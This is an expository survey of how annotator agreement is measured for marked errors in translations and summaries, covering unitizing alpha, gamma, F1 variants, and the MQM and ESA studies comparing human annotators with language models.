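Krippendorff uses "unitizing" to mean choosing where the relevant parts of a text begin and end, as annotators do when they mark errors. *Replacement of Section 12.4* (Krippendorff, 2014) describes the versions of alpha he developed for this task. The simplest measures agreement only on whether each part of the text is marked, and it uses the same formula as ordinary alpha.

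For the 20-word text, observed disagreement is 3/20 = 0.15, because three words have a mark from B but not from A. To find the expected disagreement, put both annotators' copies of the text together, which gives 40 words, 7 marked and 33 unmarked. Then work out how often two words drawn from this pool would have different labels:

2 × 7 × 33 / (40² − 21 − 33) = 0.299

The 21 is the sum of the squared lengths of the three spans (2² + 4² + 1²). Subtracting it removes pairs of words from the same span, since these can't differ. Subtracting 33 removes the pairing of each unmarked word with itself. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.299, or about 0.50. In the 200-word text it is about 0.565, almost identical to kappa.

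| Measure | 20 words | 200 words | Main thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 | Partial overlap |
| Partial-credit F1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | Near misses without overlap |
| Unitizing alpha, marked or unmarked | 0.498 | 0.565 | Where one mark ends and an adjoining one begins |
| Word-level kappa | 0.500 | 0.565 | How far apart marks are |
| Word F1 | 0.571 | 0.571 | The number of errors |
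| Any-overlap F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | The size of the overlap |
| Raw agreement | 0.850 | 0.985 | Chance, and the rarity of marks |

This version of alpha would still be 1 if A marked words 5–8 as one error and B marked them as two adjoining errors of two words each. Krippendorff has another version that compares whole spans and keeps their boundaries, as well as versions that include the labels annotators gave to their spans. Reports of a unitizing alpha should therefore name the version. In his worked example, two people mark nine stretches in all and label them from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.337 for what they marked, 0.343 when the labels count too, and 0.488 when whole labelled spans are compared. It is 0.744 when the calculation treats the labels as points on a scale and covers only the stretches that both people marked, which leaves out every disagreement about whether to mark something.

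*Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016), a manual for software that calculates these alphas, describes two restrictions that affect error marking. One annotator's spans can't overlap, so the software will reject a file in which someone has marked a misspelling inside a longer word-order error. Unless the user enters the length of the text, the software also treats the last mark as the end of the text. For A and B, the text would then end at word 15, which would lower alpha from 0.50 to 0.47. In the 200-word text, alpha would also drop to 0.47, from 0.565.

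The software also estimates how uncertain each figure is by repeatedly resampling the annotations. For its built-in example, a text of 76 units marked by two people, the 95% interval for one version of alpha runs from 0.251 to 0.532. A comparison based on a few short texts could easily give a different result with other texts. If every text has the same pre-cut units and nobody has skipped any, unitizing alpha gives the same result as ordinary alpha.

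### The gamma coefficient

None of the measures so far gives credit for marks that are close together but don't overlap. The gamma coefficient, which Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced in 2015, can do so. It pairs up the two annotators' spans in whatever way produces the least "disorder", which is a total cost for all the differences in position and category. Then

gamma = 1 − (observed disorder / expected disorder)

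The maximum is 1. Expected disorder comes from simulating many sets of randomly placed spans, so nobody can easily work out gamma by hand.

The observed disorder is easier to calculate. In the usual version, the positional dissimilarity of a pair is the distance between the two starts plus the distance between the two ends, divided by the combined length of the spans, and then squared. A's span and B's longer one start together and end two words apart, and their combined length is six words, so their dissimilarity is (2/6)² = 0.11. A span without a partner adds 1, which brings the total for A and B to 1.11. Dividing this by 1.5, the average number of spans per annotator, gives a disorder of 0.74. The expected disorder can't exceed 2, the value when no spans are paired, so gamma for these marks can't exceed 1 − 0.74/2 = 0.63, however long the text is.

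If A had marked only word 7 and B only word 8, pairing the two marks would carry a penalty of 1, while leaving both unpaired would carry a penalty of 2. Gamma therefore gives some credit for marking neighbouring words, which every F1 measure above would count as a complete miss. This helps with omissions, where annotators often mark different words next to the same gap, but gamma may also pair marks on neighbouring words that contain unrelated errors of the same category.

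A more serious limitation of gamma is that it's undefined if either annotator marks nothing in a text, so Kasner and colleagues had to skip such texts when they calculated it. But if one person marks four errors in a text and the other marks none, they clearly disagree, and skipping that text can make agreement look better than it is.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking of error finders

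Researchers often rank automatic error finders by how closely their marks match human ones. Perrella and colleagues found that earlier studies had measured this match in different ways. To test whether the choice of measure affected the rankings, they ranked 13 error finders under each measure, using translations from WMT's 2025 evaluation campaign. The table gives the positions of four of the error finders, where 1 is the best.

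| Error finder | Exact match | Any overlap | Partial credit | Character overlap | Partial credit, averaged by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AIP, secondary entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| XCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| AutoLQA41 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AIP ranked best of the 13 by exact match and second worst by character overlap. XCOMET-XL's rankings were nearly the reverse. A developer could justify choosing either one by picking the measure that favors it.

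There is no true ranking to compare these with, so Perrella and colleagues tested the measures by lengthening, at both ends, every span that four language models had marked. The longer spans locate the errors less precisely, so a sound measure should give them lower scores. Partial-credit F1 fell as the spans grew. Exact-match F1 fell almost to zero after even a small extension, which suggests that it is too strict for a task in which human annotators often disagree about boundaries. Any-overlap F1 rose, because a longer span is more likely to overlap a human mark.

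Perrella and colleagues conclude that any-overlap matching is unsuitable for ranking error finders. It would favour systems that mark longer spans, whether or not their developers meant to exploit this. The same bias applies to people. The interpreting annotator whose spans were nearly twice as long as everyone else's would overlap more of the other annotators' marks even without a better idea of where the errors were.

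### Texts without errors

The last column of the table differs from the one for partial credit only in how Perrella and colleagues combined the results from many texts. The earlier columns pool the spans from all the texts and calculate one F1 (micro-averaging). The last column calculates an F1 for each text and averages them (macro-averaging). With this change, AutoLQA41 moved from last place to first.

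In the MQM data that Perrella and colleagues used, the proportion of translations in which human annotators found no errors ranged from 18.9% to 77.4%. F1 needs a convention for these texts because there are no human marks to count. The usual one gives an F1 of 1 if neither side marks anything and 0 if only one side does. A single unnecessary mark on a clean text therefore gets the same score as missing every error in a bad one.

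In a hypothetical set of ten texts, four contain one error each and six are clean. One error finder locates all four errors exactly but also marks one harmless phrase in each of five clean texts. Its average F1 is 0.5, because it scores 1 on the four texts with errors and the one clean text it left unmarked, and 0 on the rest. A second error finder never marks anything and averages 0.6, because it scores 1 on all six clean texts. Pooling the marks from all ten texts before calculating F1 gives the first finder 0.62 and the second 0.

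Perrella and colleagues found the same effect when they deleted some of the language models' marks at random. The average F1 per text went up as they deleted more, while the pooled F1 went down. Deleting a model's mark wherever it was the only one in a text could raise the average further, because this left more texts with no marks. They recommend giving partial credit and pooling the results, which was the most robust combination they tested.

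Pooling has a cost of its own. When both sides correctly leave a text unmarked, that agreement adds nothing to pooled F1. Someone who checks medical leaflets may care a great deal about whether two annotators agree that a leaflet needs no changes. Kasner and colleagues therefore report a separate score for texts in which at least one side marked nothing:

score = 1 / (1 + number of marks made by the other side)

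The score is 1 if neither side marked anything. If only one side made marks, the score is 0.5 for one mark and 0.2 for four. A simpler option is to label every text as "contains an error" or "contains no error" and calculate kappa on those labels. A and B agree on the label for their one text, but calculating kappa would require a set of texts in which both labels occur.

### How closely human annotators agree

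Perrella and colleagues also used their recommended measure to compare human annotators with each other. They had four sets of translations in which three people had annotated each translation under MQM. They took one set of human marks as the reference and measured how well the other two sets, and the marks from four 2025 language models, matched it. The table gives partial-credit F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

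| Translations | First human comparison | Second human comparison | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 0.436 | 0.413 | 0.311 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| English to German, 2023 | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.324 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.400 |

Agreement between the human annotators ranged from about 0.28 to 0.44, so A and B's 0.40 is quite typical. WMT divides its translations among a pool of annotators, so each column of human figures combines the work of several people, and the table can't show whether some individuals agreed much better than others.

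An F1 of 0.40 can also mean different things. Two annotators might find all the same errors but place the boundaries so differently that their spans get only 40% of the possible credit, or they might mark identical boundaries but for only 40% of their errors. Better instructions about boundaries would help only in the first case. Reporting any-overlap F1 beside partial-credit F1 makes it easier to tell the two cases apart, provided the report also gives the average length of each annotator's spans. If any-overlap F1 is much higher, as it is for A and B, at least some of the disagreement is about boundaries.

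### Comparing agreement on marks with agreement on scores

F1 and alpha can't be compared directly, because an F1 of 0 means that no marks matched, whereas an alpha of 0 means that agreement was no better than chance. If a study reports an F1 of 0.40 for marked errors and an alpha of 0.80 for grades, those scores don't mean that the annotators agreed twice as well on the grades. The thresholds for interpreting alpha, such as 0.667 and 0.8, don't apply to F1 either.

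Comparing how each figure changes within one study is safer and doesn't require converting one scale into the other. If the same people mark and grade the same texts before and after a training session, and F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.55 while alpha stays at 0.80, the training probably helped them agree on the marks but not on the grades.

In 2025, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli compared scores from automatic systems and human evaluators, and found that the systems consistently matched or surpassed the humans. For marked spans in the same translations, using the same human annotations, a language model beat a human comparison only twice, narrowly on Chinese to English and by about 0.02 on English to Chinese. Perrella and colleagues hypothesize that scores don't reflect some of the systems' mistakes. If a system misses a real error and marks a false one of the same severity elsewhere, the translation's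 MQM score doesn't change. Differences in the measures could also explain some of the contrast.

Agreement on marks and agreement on grades for the same texts can each be compared with chance. For marks, chance agreement is the average F1 after many rounds of moving each of B's spans to a random place in the text, keeping its length. For grades, it is the average agreement after many rounds of shuffling B's grades among the texts. Each average estimates how much agreement comes from the annotators' habits alone, such as how long their marks are or how high they tend to grade. The actual figures can then be rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, as kappa does for words. Rescaling doesn't make the two measures equally strict. A measure for grades may give a lot of credit when one annotator gives 70 and the other 72, while F1 for marks gives none when they mark adjacent words.

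Often the most useful way to compare two annotators is to ask what would change if one's judgments replaced the other's. An editor who had only B's marks would look at two places, but with only A's marks would look at just one of them. For grades, one can count how many essays would pass under one teacher and fail under the other, or how often two translation systems would swap places in a ranking. A school might find that only 2% of its pass decisions depend on which teacher grades the essay, while a third of the errors its students are told to correct depend on which teacher marks them. These percentages are also on different scales, but the school can decide how much each matters.

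## Agreement in translation assessment

WMT has asked people to judge translations in several ways. In its first campaign, in 2006, participants rated each translation from 1 to 5 for both meaning and fluency. From 2008 they ranked translations against each other, from 2017 they scored each one from 0 to 100, and later they marked errors. Researchers have since used more than one method on the same translations, which lets them compare how well people agree under each. Agreement is low both on the marked errors and on the scores of individual segments. People agree well mainly on averages over many segments.

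### Direct scoring, MQM and ESA

In direct scoring, the annotator compares a translated segment with the original, usually with the rest of the document in view, and gives only an overall score, which in WMT's version runs from 0 to 100. A system's score is the average of its segment scores.

In MQM, annotators mark the errors in a translation, and a formula calculates the score from those marks. MQM began as a general catalogue of translation errors, which EU research projects developed between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that WMT researchers adopted.

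1. The annotator reads the segments in order and highlights each error as narrowly as possible. Two mistranslated words in a sentence are two errors. If one stretch of text has several things wrong with it, the annotator marks only the most severe.
2. Each error gets a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does neither.
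3. The annotator marks at most five errors in a segment, choosing the most severe. If the segment is too garbled to separate one error from another, a single "non-translation" mark covers all of it.
4. The researchers add 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Minor punctuation errors count only 0.1, and a non-translation counts 25. The result runs from 0 (no errors) to 25 (the worst possible).

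Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable and telling the systems apart.

If the leaflet about the bridge were a translation, Ines's marks would come to 6 points under MQM (one major error and one minor) and Paul's to 11 (two major and one minor), although both think the text deserves 70 out of 100. The formula does not use the position or length of the marks. Freitag and colleagues left out length because they thought it added little once they knew an error's category and severity.

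ESA combines marks with a direct score. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe two steps.

1. The annotator highlights each error and labels it minor or major, without choosing a category. For missing content, there is a special tag at the end of the text to mark.
2. With the marks still in view, the annotator gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The instructions describe what 0, 33, 66 and 100 mean.

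Under ESA, the score doesn't have to follow from the marks. The tutorial for annotators includes an unnatural translation that they should score at about 70 without marking anything. Ines and Paul could therefore keep their matching grades.

The instructions also say that highlighting the "rough area" of an error is enough. Kocmi and colleagues gave their MQM annotators the same advice, so some disagreement about boundaries in their data is to be expected.

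ESA is quicker than MQM, and annotators don't have to learn a list of categories. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, a typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM. WMT now usually uses ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for two of the language pairs that people evaluated and ESA for the rest.

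### Why researchers wanted marks

Researchers already knew from studies like Lommel and colleagues' that agreement on marked errors was poor. In 2018, Klubička and colleagues called agreement on such tasks "notoriously low". Researchers moved to MQM anyway because direct scores seemed to rank systems in the wrong order.

Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 campaign. For each direction they chose ten sets of translations, including two or three by people. Six professional translators marked errors under MQM, with three of them reading each segment. Six other professionals and a group of crowd workers gave direct scores from 0 to 6.

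WMT's original scores ranked some human translations much lower than MQM did. One English-to-German version, in which linguists had paraphrased an existing translation, came last of ten in WMT's scores but third under MQM, behind only the other two human versions. A human Chinese-to-English translation rose from last of the nine that WMT had scored to second of ten under MQM. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check, while professionals can see that a freer one is correct.

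This is good evidence for employing professionals, but weaker evidence for asking them to mark errors. The professionals who gave only a score from 0 to 6 also put every human translation above every machine translation, and their rankings mostly matched those from MQM. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM better separates systems of similar quality, citing two Chinese-to-English systems that were 0.04 points apart in the professionals' direct scores and, according to the results table, 0.29 apart under MQM. But the two scales are different. The gap is about 29% of the distance between the best and worst machine systems in the direct scores and about 35% under MQM, which is only a small improvement.

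They also wanted annotators to mark errors because an annotator who has to point to an error is less likely to penalise a translation just for being free. Researchers can also reuse the marks, giving more weight to terminology for one purpose and to style for another, which they can't do with a single score such as 4 out of 6.

Low agreement on individual marks was tolerable because the main purpose was to rank systems, and errors of judgment partly cancel out in an average. Freitag and colleagues estimated that each system would need 951 segment ratings for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to produce a ranking close to the one from their full data (a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means the same order). Collecting that many ratings is practical for a yearly competition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on one mark in one document.

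### Comparing ESA with MQM

Kocmi and colleagues tested both schemes on English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign. They chose 74 documents containing 207 segments, for which they had 12 machine translations and one human translation. One group of eight bilingual speakers and another of ten translators used ESA. Ten annotators experienced in MQM then marked the same translations under that scheme, and the researchers compared these marks with the MQM marks WMT had already collected. Annotators repeated the ESA and MQM tasks two months later.

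The table gives Pearson correlations between scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, even if one annotator is always harsher, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Scores compared | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of annotators | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| The same annotators, two months apart | 0.40 | 0.19 |

ESA did better in both rows, but neither scheme did well. Strangely, the annotators agreed less with their own earlier scores than one group did with another, so the exact values are probably not very dependable. Which scheme did better also depends on the statistic. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA was ahead on every measure, but MQM was ahead on Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores, when the same people repeated the task (0.21 against 0.15).

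The comparison between groups is also unfair to MQM. Both ESA groups used the same interface, while WMT's MQM annotators had used a different one and had seen the translations in a different order. More importantly, WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new MQM group only 0.53. The ratio is just over six, though the figure in the paper's text is seven. An average of 0.53 means that the new group left at least 47% of the segments unmarked, which gave them a perfect score. WMT's annotators left only 31% unmarked. Two groups' scores can't correlate well if one group gives about half of the segments the same score. The two ESA groups differed much less, with 0.45 and 1.00 marks per segment.

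Kocmi and colleagues then measured how often marks overlapped by at least one character. They label the figures as ESA in the table's caption but as MQM in the text. The text must be right, because some rows compare error categories, which ESA doesn't collect.

| What had to match | Two MQM groups | Same MQM annotators, two months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the same text | 50.2% | 29.3% |
| Text and severity | 23.7% | 16.9% |
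| Text and category | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| Text, severity and category | 10.0% | 11.6% |

In the first row, people agree more with strangers than with themselves, probably because the two groups marked such different numbers of errors. Someone who marks six times as many errors will overlap more of another person's marks by accident, so the 50.2% overestimates how well two similar groups would agree. Accidental overlaps are less likely to match in severity and category, and when both have to match, the difference between the columns almost disappears.

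Stable habits can't explain the 29.3%, because a person who always marks long spans, or who never objects to "very unique", should do the same two months later. The remaining explanations are oversights, a day-to-day shift in what the person counts as an error, and different choices between equally good corrections. Oversights probably play a large part. When Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, showed professional annotators their own earlier marks, the annotators kept more than 80% of them unchanged and added many new ones. However, seeing a mark may also make it easier to accept.

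As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so the location of these errors was known. One sentence became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases but marked the damaged words in only 56%. MQM annotators scored it lower in 78% of cases and marked the words in 76%. So ESA annotators often lowered the score without marking the reason, as their instructions allowed. Under MQM, an unmarked error does not affect the score. The MQM annotators' greater experience of marking errors may also have helped them.

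ESA scores therefore contain information that the marks don't. Kocmi and colleagues confirmed this by applying the MQM formula to the ESA marks. In both ESA groups, these scores matched WMT's MQM scores less well than the annotators' direct scores did, with rank correlations of 0.17 against 0.23 in the first group and 0.24 against 0.25 in the second. Annotators evidently don't mark everything that influences their scores, even if, as Freitag and colleagues assumed, any score rests at least implicitly on errors the annotator has noticed.

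Despite this disagreement, the averages were stable. The 13 sets of translations form 78 pairs, and both ESA and the new MQM group ordered about 95% of them the same way WMT's MQM annotators had.

### Results from more languages

English to German is only one language pair, and it is unusually well studied. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement on three much broader collections. The first was WMT's 2023 MQM data for English to German and Chinese to English. The second was a private collection of web pages in 70 language pairs, marked under MQM by two sets of professional annotators. The third was WMT's 2025 ESA data, with 14 language pairs. Most segments were long, and English originals in the first two collections averaged about 140 words.

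The table gives F1 between human annotators. In the rows for major and minor errors, marks match only if they overlap and have the same severity. The last row gives agreement that a segment contains no errors.

| Agreement on | MQM, 2 language pairs | MQM, 70 language pairs | ESA, 14 language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
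| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The figures for any overlap are low for such a lenient measure. Imprecise boundaries can't explain the 0.36 in the 70-pair collection, so the annotators must often have marked separate parts of the text.

In both WMT collections, annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, perhaps because a changed meaning is more obvious than a clumsy phrase. The 70-pair collection shows the opposite. Agreement also varied with the kind of error. In WMT's 2023 data, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for terms that didn't suit their context. These figures are lower than the overall one partly because both annotators had to choose the same category.

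An F1 of 0.10 for error-free segments means that if two annotators each left 20 segments unmarked, they would have only two in common. With the 2025 ESA data, they would share about nine. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the low MQM figures to long segments and to disagreement about minor errors, since several paragraphs of good translation nearly always contain something that one person would call a small flaw. But the ESA segments were also long, so length can't be the only reason. The languages, annotators and translations also differed, and F1 for this label tends to be higher when more segments really are free of errors.

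Riley and colleagues report lower agreement for the same 2023 campaign. Before anyone revised their marks, character F1 between professional annotators was 0.31 to 0.35, compared with Almaghout and colleagues' 0.43. Riley and colleagues used only the news texts and gave half credit when two people marked the same characters with different severities, whereas Almaghout and colleagues ignored severity when comparing characters. The stricter rule probably explains some of the gap.

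The scores were not reliable either. For MQM scores, Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667 for nearly all of the 70 language pairs. The exceptions included Russian to English and Chinese to English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha was close to zero or negative. Agreement was particularly low for pairs that didn't include English, perhaps because suitable annotators were harder to find. For ESA scores, alpha was also below 0.667 for nearly all combinations of language pair and text type. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult task, though lowering it wouldn't make the scores more consistent.

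A simpler test of the scores is whether two annotators agree on which of two translations of the same segment is better. Riley and colleagues calculated this from MQM scores, with "equal" as a third answer, and found that annotators agreed 53% to 58% of the time.

Almaghout and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace human annotators. In the 70-pair collection, they replaced one person's scores with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Agreement rose significantly for 25 language pairs and fell significantly for seven. Twenty of the 25 were pairs without English, where the human annotators had agreed poorly, so the rise reflects their poor agreement as much as the model's ability. The model did less well at marking errors, particularly in the ESA data, where its character F1 with human annotators was 0.17, compared with 0.43 between people. All four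 models tested also had trouble giving positions. They returned the words they marked as wrong along with start and end positions, but at least 80% of the positions pointed to different words, so the researchers had to search the text for the quoted words.

### The Egyptian Arabic exception

ESA scores for English to Egyptian Arabic had an alpha above 0.90 for every type of text, far higher than for almost any other language pair. The high agreement came from a rule in the instructions, not from annotators being better at judging quality. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic. Under the instructions, annotators mark such a translation from beginning to end and give it a score of 0, and they did so consistently.

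A large group of zeros can raise alpha even if people agree on nothing else. Suppose two annotators score four translations that are in the right variety of Arabic. One gives them 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the other gives them 70, 90, 60 and 80. Alpha is 0.13, hardly better than chance. If they also both give 0 to six translations in the wrong variety, alpha rises to 0.97, although they still disagree just as much about the first four. The squared differences between 0 and scores like 80 make the disagreement expected by chance much larger than the actual disagreement. Artstein's overall alpha for the computer character's replies hid a weakness in the same way.

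The rule about the wrong variety probably raised agreement on the marks as well, because two people who each mark an entire translation will match perfectly. The ESA averages in the table above include Egyptian Arabic, so they may slightly overstate agreement. The language models Almaghout and colleagues tested had the same instruction but gave translations in the wrong variety high scores for accuracy, which made their agreement with the annotators worse than chance.

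Dialects may also have helped people agree in *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), where native speakers marked errors in translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Agreement was unusually good for the 377 items that two people marked, with an F1 of 0.82 for any overlap and 0.76 for characters, nearly twice as high as in the WMT data. In translations into the dialects, between 40% and 82% of the errors were failures such as slipping into Standard Arabic or another dialect, which a native speaker can easily notice. It may also have helped that the translations were single sentences from television dialogue and that the guidelines included Arabic examples. The study didn't separate these influences.

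Exact-match F1 in their study was only 0.44. The annotators usually marked the same part of the sentence but often chose different boundaries, so clearer boundary rules would probably help more here than in the 70-pair collection.

### A study in which the marks seem to agree better

In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) report better agreement on marks than on segments. They compared translations by the language model GPT-4 with those by people with different levels of experience, using eight sets of 200 sentences. Two experts marked each set under MQM, after practising on the first ten sentences and discussing feedback with the researchers.

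Yan and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.555 for spans and an average kappa of 0.321 for segments. These averages include two rows of older WMT data that they added for reference. For their own eight sets, the averages are 0.574 and 0.347. The span figure is higher than the segment figure in every row.

This looks like a counterexample to the idea that people agree better on overall judgments than on locations, but it's unclear what the figures measure. The paper doesn't say what label each segment had when kappa was calculated, how the spans were converted into data for alpha, or whether agreement was measured before or after two more experts revised the marks. If the segment labels were MQM scores, the segment figure could be low partly because ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses, while some versions of alpha do.

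A fair comparison would measure agreement on whether an error is present, using the same coefficient for words and sentences. For example, the researchers could label every word as "wrong" or "not wrong" and every sentence as "contains an error" or "contains no error", then calculate alpha for each set of labels. If alpha were lower for words, the annotators would agree more on which sentences were faulty than on where the errors were. The researchers could also calculate alpha for the sentence scores, with credit for near misses, but that would measure something different and couldn't replace alpha for the sentence labels.

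The eight sets can be compared on one measure at a time using the published figures. Russian to English had by far the highest agreement on spans, at 0.875, but only the fourth highest on segments, at 0.341. English to Chinese had the highest agreement on segments, at 0.544, and 0.579 on spans. So even with the same annotators and sentences, good agreement on one measure didn't reliably come with good agreement on the other.

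Holistic judgments aren't necessarily easy. Before collecting any marks, Yan and colleagues asked six experts to choose the better translation in 40 pairs, each with one version by GPT-4 and one by a professional translator. On average, two experts made the same choice 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because of this result, the researchers turned to MQM.

### Longer texts

Translation researchers increasingly ask people to judge whole paragraphs and documents, because a sentence can look correct on its own but be wrong in context. *Comparing Agreement in Sentence and Document Level MT Evaluation*, an article from the translation company RWS, gives examples in which only the surrounding text shows whether "you" means one person or several, or what "it" refers to. More context should make the judgments more accurate, but it also gives annotators more to read and remember.

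Kocmi and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Sheila Castilho as finding that scoring a whole paragraph is more demanding than scoring sentences and makes annotators agree less on scores. When asked for comments, their own annotators complained mainly that some documents were too long.

The evidence about marks is less direct, because none of the marking studies above varied the length while keeping the texts and annotators the same. Magdy and colleagues found high agreement on single sentences and Almaghout and colleagues found low agreement on long web pages, but their studies differed in almost everything else. Lommel and colleagues found little agreement even on single sentences, so short texts don't guarantee it.

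Segment length must, however, affect agreement on which segments are error-free. Suppose two annotators each leave 80% of sentences unmarked, and both leave the same 70% unmarked. If each segment is one sentence, F1 for error-free segments is 0.70/0.80, or 0.88. Now suppose each segment is ten sentences long and, for simplicity, that how one sentence is marked doesn't affect the next. Each annotator will leave 10.7% of segments entirely unmarked (0.80^10), and both will leave the same 2.8% unmarked (0.70^10). F1 falls to 0.26, although neither annotator has marked any sentence differently. A low F1 for long error-free segments may therefore be a poor measure of how closely people agree from sentence to sentence.

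Length also affects MQM because annotators can mark at most five errors per segment. If two annotators notice the same eight equally serious errors in a long segment, each has to choose five. They might have as few as two marks in common, and their scores would still be identical.

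## Agreement in checking summaries and reports against their sources

A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail it. Researchers often call such errors hallucinations, especially when a language model wrote the summary.

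A summary can be true but unfaithful to its source. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give the example of a summary that calls water odourless when its source says water has a smell.

A source should make errors easier to locate, because it can settle which of two conflicting statements is wrong. If the leaflet about the bridge were a summary of the parish records, those records would show which year was wrong. Omissions also cause less trouble, since a summary can leave things out and still be faithful. But an annotator who calls a statement unsupported has to be sure that nothing in the source supports it, and the source may be thousands of words long.

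Annotators can rate the faithfulness of a whole summary, label pre-cut clauses as supported or unsupported, or mark unsupported words wherever they find them. Agreement in these tasks ranges from excellent to very poor. The highest agreement scores mostly come from studies in which annotators didn't have to find the error themselves.

### Rating whole summaries and labelling clauses

Krishna and colleagues looked at 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. In 37 of them, people judged each summary as a whole. Only 12 of the 44 papers reported any agreement figure. To find out whether judging smaller units would help, Krishna and colleagues compared it with judging whole summaries, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Both people and machines had written the summaries, which averaged a little over 200 words.

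In the whole-summary method, three annotators rated each summary, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 1 to 5 for the articles. In the clause method, the researchers split the summaries into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, and three annotators labelled each clause as supported or unsupported. Each annotator's score for a summary was the percentage of its clauses they labelled as supported. The table gives the average standard deviation of the three annotators' scores, after converting every score to a 100-point scale. A lower number means the scores were closer together.

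| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Averaged clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

For the third row, the researchers prevented the summarising systems from copying six or more consecutive words from the article. Clause labels had a much smaller advantage on these summaries than on the stories. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

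Krishna and colleagues conclude that annotators agree better when they judge clauses, and recommend the method for long summaries. The annotators' scores did agree better, but this could happen for several reasons that have little to do with whether people agree about what is wrong.

One difference is the scale. If the five points for the biomedical articles become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, three annotators who give 4, 4 and 3 have a standard deviation of 12 or 14, depending on the formula. That is about the average in the table, so a typical disagreement may have been one person differing by one step. By contrast, in a summary with twenty clauses, a disagreement about one clause moves a score by only 5 points. Annotators rating a whole summary must also decide how much each error should lower the score, which is already fixed in the clause method.

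The two tasks also used different annotators. Those who labelled clauses had first scored at least 85% on a test using summaries with planted errors. The researchers hired new people to rate the biomedical summaries, because labelling clauses might have influenced the first group's ratings. This was sensible, but some of the difference in the table may come from the change of annotators.

Averaging alone also narrows the spread, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose Ines and Paul each reject four clauses of a twenty-clause summary, with none in common. Both scores are 80, so the spread is zero, although they disagree about every clause that either of them rejected.

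The spread in scores also depends on the number of labels. In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues recalculated the scores from random samples of the clauses. They didn't change anyone's labels, so the annotators' agreement about each clause stayed the same. With half of the clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%, partly because each annotator's score came from a different sample. For the biomedical articles, clause scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more than the whole-summary ratings did.

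### Did they agree on which clauses were wrong?

According to an appendix to the paper, all three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the biomedical ones. Random labelling would have produced 25%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical articles.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the F1 between two annotators, which is easier to compare with results for marked spans. When three people don't all agree on a yes-or-no label, one of the three possible pairs still does. For the biomedical summaries, two annotators therefore agreed on 0.74 + 0.26/3 = 82.7% of clauses and disagreed on 17.3%. A kappa of 0.53 then implies an expected agreement of about 0.63, which means that the rarer label, presumably "unsupported", made up about 24.4% of all labels. F1 for that label is

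1 − 0.173 / (2 × 0.244) ≈ 0.64.

The same calculation gives about 0.83 for the stories. So a second annotator would usually reject a clause that the first had rejected in a story summary, but would accept about a third of such clauses in a biomedical summary.

The spread of the scores was fairly similar for the two kinds of summary (6.8 for the stories, and 7.3 or 9.3 for the articles), but the kappas were far apart, so the scores alone would not have shown the difference in agreement. Krishna and colleagues were right that their clause annotators agreed reasonably well, at least on the stories, but the evidence is in the appendix, not in the narrower spread.

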